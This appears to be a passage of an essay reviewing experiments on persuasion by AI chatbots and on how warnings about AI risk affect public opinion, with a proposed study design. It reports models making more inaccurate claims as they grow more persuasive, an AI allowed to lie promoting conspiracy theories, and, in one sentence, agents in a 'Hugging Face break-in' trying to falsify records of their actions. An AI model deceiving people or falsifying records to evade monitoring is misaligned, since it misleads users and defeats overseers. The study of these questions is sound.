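Most people's opinions on AI are less like conspiracy theories, which are unusual beliefs, than like their opinions on health care or immigration. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied opinions of this more ordinary kind. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' instructions at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points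 on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, the largest shift of the eight strategies tested.

Two techniques that campaigners admire, moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring messages to personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. People who disagreed with the AI at the start moved about 15 points, compared with 9 across all participants. They had more room to move, so they weren't necessarily easier to persuade, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that opponents are immune to argument. Human canvassers may be better than AI models at techniques that depend on warmth.

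Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was strong, but its plausible range ran from almost zero to almost perfect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later reported a similar pattern in people, where those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive. It also reported that slowing the AI's output to limit how much it could say reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. The paper leaves open why claims help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without evaluating the claims.

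The last possibility should worry supporters of the evidence view, because someone who is lying can also produce a long list of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the set-ups the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

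The models may have made false claims only because they ran short of true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. If false claims don't make a message more persuasive, a campaigner with enough true and relevant facts would lose little by sticking to them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested directly whether truth has an advantage. They chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue either for it or against it, with permission to lie. In their first experiment, the AI lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be chance. People rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as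 more informative and its arguments as better. Alexander had hoped that reasoned argument would favour the side that is right. On average it didn't here, because one side could invent its reasons and the listener couldn't check them.

This changed when the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, which restored much of truth's advantage but not all of it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, and the AI could still make people more inclined to believe them with claims that were now mostly true, much as true figures could mislead patients in Brown's example of the heart drug.

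### Facts chosen to persuade

These experiments suggest that the choice between facts and persuasion is partly a false one. Most of the chatbots had instructions to persuade, and they did it best by giving evidence. That supports the persuasion view's claim that a message can have a goal, and the evidence view's claim that facts can change minds. It doesn't support the persuasion view's emphasis on framing and messengers, or the evidence view's preference for balance, because the chatbots chose facts that favoured one side. Even the version in *Just the facts* that didn't otherwise try to persuade was meant to supply evidence against the theory. None of these experiments set out both sides of an open question and let people decide.

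*Just the facts* also gives the candour view some support. People who knew that the AI was meant to change their minds changed them anyway, so a communicator with good evidence may lose little by admitting that she wants to persuade.

It is less certain how far this applies to warnings about AI. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked is wrong about an event that left plenty of evidence, while experts disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control. Campaigners therefore have fewer decisive facts to offer, and those who imitate a chatbot's long list may be tempted to pad it. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys. Those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked for longer than their fee required, but it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. Most warnings about AI reach the public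 through videos, articles and books, where campaigners can't ask each person what she thinks.

When campaigners meet people, answer comments or brief officials, they can start by asking for the other person's reasons. If an engineer says that monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI, a campaigner can tell her that many of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in looked for ways to falsify the record of what they did. If she says that the story was a publicity stunt, that fact won't help, but it may help to tell her that the victim disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did.

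## What experiments with AI-risk messages have found

Few people have tested warnings about AI directly. Their tests suggest that a warning usually makes people more worried right after they read or hear it. It is less clear which kind of warning works best or how long the worry lasts. The people behind several of the tests wanted the public to worry more.

### Do warnings raise concern?

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports one of the earlier experiments. In 2023 the group, which advocates reducing threats to humanity's survival, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults online, in ten batches of 50. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, watched a video or read a news article, and then estimated it again. The researchers used real media coverage, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning and a short explainer from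 Vox. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles, although participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels.

Everyone in these surveys saw a warning, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed without one. The group also counted people as more aware if their estimate rose, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or fell. If 30% of people had raised their estimate at random and another 30% had lowered it, the group would still have counted the warning as working on 30% of them. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem.

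Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a better comparison in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets of articles and asked for their views on AI before and after. Four packets were neutral explainers. The fifth, which the researchers called "Doomsday", collected published warnings, including one that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read the warnings changed their views substantially. However, the researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, which removed only 3 of the 100 people who read the warnings but 38 of the 200 who read one of the neutral packets. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read.

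The experiment included the warnings only to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. It mainly compared neutral texts that did or didn't describe AI in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and found little or no immediate difference in readers' views. Describing AI in human terms probably doesn't add much worry by itself, though retelling the Hugging Face break-in as the rise of an AI civilisation may win attention.

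*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms that AI already causes. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms, and it could still distract governments and funders, who have to divide limited money and time.

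### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested whether the tone of a warning about AI matters. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read different versions of an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or people lose control of it, and the fourth was a control. One version covered only the risks, one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

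The fearful article did the most to raise perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the risk of an existential catastrophe as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, and in Johanna's analysis this reduced its effect on perceived risk. In the experiment on nuclear power, people also trusted the more persuasive text less.

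Support for a federal agency to regulate AI followed a different pattern. All three articles raised it, and average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could be chance. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article did well because readers found it more credible and thought regulation was more likely to work. That makes sense, since people have little reason to support a rule if they have read only about the danger and nothing about what might reduce it.

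Johanna wrote all three articles herself to keep them similar, but there was only one for each tone. The hopeful article also included information about solutions that the fearful one left out, so its effect may have come from that information rather than the tone. She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that readers should treat the results with caution. Even so, this is the most useful of these tests for the dispute about persuasion, because it had a control group and measured credibility as well as belief.

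### Letting people hear objections

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. Some of the polls listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main poll, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

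This fits the wider research on two-sided messages, in which unanswered objections make a message slightly less persuasive. But 40 people is a small sample, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments. Only some polls included them, so another difference between the polls could have caused the result. The small rise in the main poll could also be chance.

People's ratings of how compelling they find an argument are evidently a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs about AI risk. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

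The argument from expert opinion did worst. It implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, while participants' average estimate before reading anything was 24%, so a participant with that estimate who trusted the experts should have lowered it. This makes the result weaker evidence against campaigns that rely on famous signatories.

An audience can become more worried about AI risk even when it hears objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports this result from an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. One counterargument was that language models may understand human values better than earlier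 kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Unlike the counterarguments in the polls, these were put to someone who could answer them.

Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median overstates the change because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so in that part of the scale the median could only stay where it was or jump by 20 points.

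Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Some may have left because they weren't convinced. If all 40 had kept their original views, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This pattern is a reason not to assume that experts would react as newcomers do, though two people are too few to show that experts found the argument weak. The audience was unusually worried from the start. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

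### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 different sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The theme generally mattered more than how a message presented it. The researchers advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children.

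This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them changed a belief. Suppose the message about jobs would lead 12 in 100 people to contact a politician, and the one about extinction would lead 10. If everyone slightly preferred the jobs message, the extinction message would lose every comparison with it, despite being nearly as effective. The extinction message would also be more effective than no message, but participants couldn't choose that option. The dummy argument about music is another reason for caution, since people can find a message compelling without becoming more worried about AI.

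Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score would have been zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. A better line about extinction might have raised that theme's score too. Still, the result shows that if a campaign can run only one short message to the American public, a message about jobs is a safer choice than a typical one about extinction.

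### From current problems to future ones

In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests with separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women. It recommends starting with problems people already recognise, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. The speaker then moves to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face break-in, then to future catastrophes, and finally to the rules that could prevent them.

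The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

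Research on discounting would predict a change in this direction, since the break-in doesn't require anyone to trust an executive. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In the August version, the firm acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report testing the same material in a different order, so the case for presenting current problems before future ones is mostly the firm's own starting assumption. The summary also doesn't give the number of participants or name the funder.

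In the first round, in August, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government safety tests, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. If the wider public responds the same way, a campaign for these rules wouldn't need to convince anyone that AI might cause extinction, though a campaign for a worldwide halt probably would.

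### Comparing the tests

| Test | Who ran it | People | Compared with | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and videos, 2023 | Advocacy group | 500 | Their own earlier answers | Extinction estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | No control group |
| Fearful and hopeful articles | Student with a grant | 1,200 | Control group | Fear raised perceived risk most but was less credible | One article for each tone |
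| Short arguments | Research group | About 570 | Their own earlier answers | Slight rise without counterarguments, fall with them | Only 40 people saw counterarguments |
| Eighteen messages, 2025 | Campaign and policy groups | 1,063 | Other messages | Jobs best, extinction worst | Didn't measure belief |
| Harvard talk, 2026 | The speaker and the host | 89 | Their own earlier answers | Mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | Audience chose to come |
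| Packet of warnings, 2026 | University researchers | 97 of 815 | Neutral packets | Views changed substantially | Uneven exclusions |
| Dial tests, 2026 | Research firm, client unnamed | Not stated | An earlier script | Break-in convinced conservatives better than executives did | Several changes at once |

Three of the seven experiments compare people only or mainly with their own earlier answers. But people may change an answer simply because a survey made them think about the subject, or because they can't remember what they said. In the AI Impacts polls, people who answered with a slider changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button. A control group that sees no warning shows how much answers change anyway.

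Respondents may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who answers a question about extinction, reads an article on how AI could kill everyone, and then gets the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to give that answer but don't remove it. A control group doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because people who read about something else don't get the same hint. Comparing two warnings with the same apparent aim is better, since both groups can guess equally well.

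Self-selection matters most for the Harvard talk, because people who attend an evening talk about the risk of human extinction are already interested in the subject. Paid survey panels have a milder version of this problem, since their members have to sign up.

All of these tests also measured reactions during the same session. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that applied here, the 6.8-point rise in its surveys would shrink to 3.4 points, but this is a guess because no one surveyed the participants again later. The chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories had lasting effects, but the chatbots responded to each person's own reasons, which an article can't do.

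Finally, the researchers paid people to read or listen to messages that most of them would otherwise have scrolled past. This puts *n*, the share who notice a message, close to 1 in the formula *n × u × b*. The tests can show whether people understand and believe a warning, but a dull, fully credible text would do better in such a test than in public.

### A poll that barely moved

If warnings raise concern in experiments, years of warnings might also raise it in national polls. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* reported in May 2023 that 61% of adults thought AI posed risks to humanity. In August 2025, 58% of adults said AI could risk the future of humankind, according to Quartz, while 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology. In October 2026, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 62% of registered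 voters saw this risk, roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025. The Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls for a slowdown from the heads of the largest AI companies all happened between those two polls.

Nobody knows what the poll figure would have been without the warnings, so its staying level doesn't mean they failed. The industry was advertising, and millions of people were using chatbots at work without disaster, which may have reassured them. If this would have lowered the figure by five points, the warnings prevented a five-point drop.

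The polls could also miss a modest rise. The margins of error were 2 points in October 2026 and, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 1.5 points in August 2025. The margin for the change between the two polls is therefore about 2.5 points, and slightly more among voters alone. If campaigners reached a quarter of the 38% of voters who don't agree that AI could threaten humanity, and convinced one in ten of the people they reached, agreement would rise by just under one point, which is too little for the polls to detect reliably.

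That explanation works less well for September's news. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If 69% of the doubters had followed it and one in ten of those followers had changed their minds, the total would have risen by 2.6 points, about the smallest change the polls could show. So either the news convinced no more than about a tenth of the doubters who followed it, or something else pushed people the other way. This is evidence against the idea that a dramatic warning will quickly win over the remaining doubters.

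The Reuters/Ipsos question also doesn't distinguish between degrees of risk. Anyone who thinks that AI *could* threaten humanity can agree, whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. If warnings moved people from seeing a moderate risk to thinking destruction almost certain, the Public First poll would show the shift because it offered several grades of risk, but the Reuters/Ipsos figure wouldn't change.

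People can also agree that AI is dangerous without thinking of it unprompted. In 2023, when 61% agreed that AI posed risks to humanity, more than 90% of the participants in Existential Risk Observatory's surveys didn't mention AI when asked to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Much of a campaign's work may be getting people who agree when a pollster asks to raise the subject themselves. The question about humanity's future also doesn't measure how highly voters rank AI among their priorities, which Trippenbach and colleagues want to raise.

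The national figure could have stayed the same while many people changed their minds, if Republicans grew calmer and Democrats grew more worried. In the 2023 poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the figures that TheBlaze published in September 2026, Trump's 2024 voters were less worried than Kamala Harris's, by 11 points. The pollsters and questions were different, so this may not be a real reversal.

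Answers to other questions did change. The share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Campaigners can't take credit for these changes, because news of wars and layoffs may have caused them. But the changes show that Americans' views on AI weren't fixed, and they fit the claim that worries about jobs grow more easily than worries about extinction.

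### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared persuasive and balanced texts about AI risk and then measured trust in the writers weeks later. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes fairly close. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, who each read either a sober argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future, an older warning mostly about other technologies, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements about AI before and after reading, but Field didn't ask how much they trusted the writers, and each text had only about 28 readers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) measures how warnings affect trust in chatbots as a source of health information, not trust in whoever gives the warning, and an accurate warning may rightly lower trust in chatbots.

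A better experiment would randomly assign people to read one of five texts. Four would describe the Hugging Face break-in at the same length and under the same author's name. One of these would be persuasive, one balanced and one a blunt statement of belief. The fourth would present the evidence evenly and then openly recommend a policy. The fifth would be about something else. Researchers would need several versions of each text, written by different people, so that one unusually good article didn't decide the result.

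| When | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Start | Answer questions on many subjects, including AI risk and trust in AI researchers |
| Week 2 | Read one text, then rate their own concern, the text and its author |
| Week 6 | Half read a critic's reply that supplies what the persuasive text left out, then everyone rates the author again |
| Week 10 | Read a new warning by the same author and one by a different AI researcher, then say how far they believe each |

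Asking about AI two weeks early, among other subjects, makes it harder for participants to guess the purpose of the study. The critic's reply would show how much less readers trust a one-sided text once they learn what it omitted, which the nuclear experiment couldn't measure. In week 10, the warning by the same author would show whether the text had reduced that author's credibility, and the warning by the other researcher would show whether it had also reduced the field's credibility. The control group would provide a baseline, since its members would be reading both authors for the first time.

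The experiment would have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. In the nuclear experiment, trust in the producers of the two texts differed by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation was about 1.4 points, *d* is 0.2 and each group needs 400 people. The experiment would have nine groups, one for each of the four texts with and without the critic's reply and one control group, so it would need 3,600 people. If a third of participants dropped out before week 10, the researchers would have to start with 5,400.

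They would also need a separate test of engagement, in which people scroll through a feed of headlines and open only what interests them.

Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average. Paying 5,400 participants the same amount would cost about $89,000, not counting staff or the test of engagement. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend more than that each month on AI-safety media.
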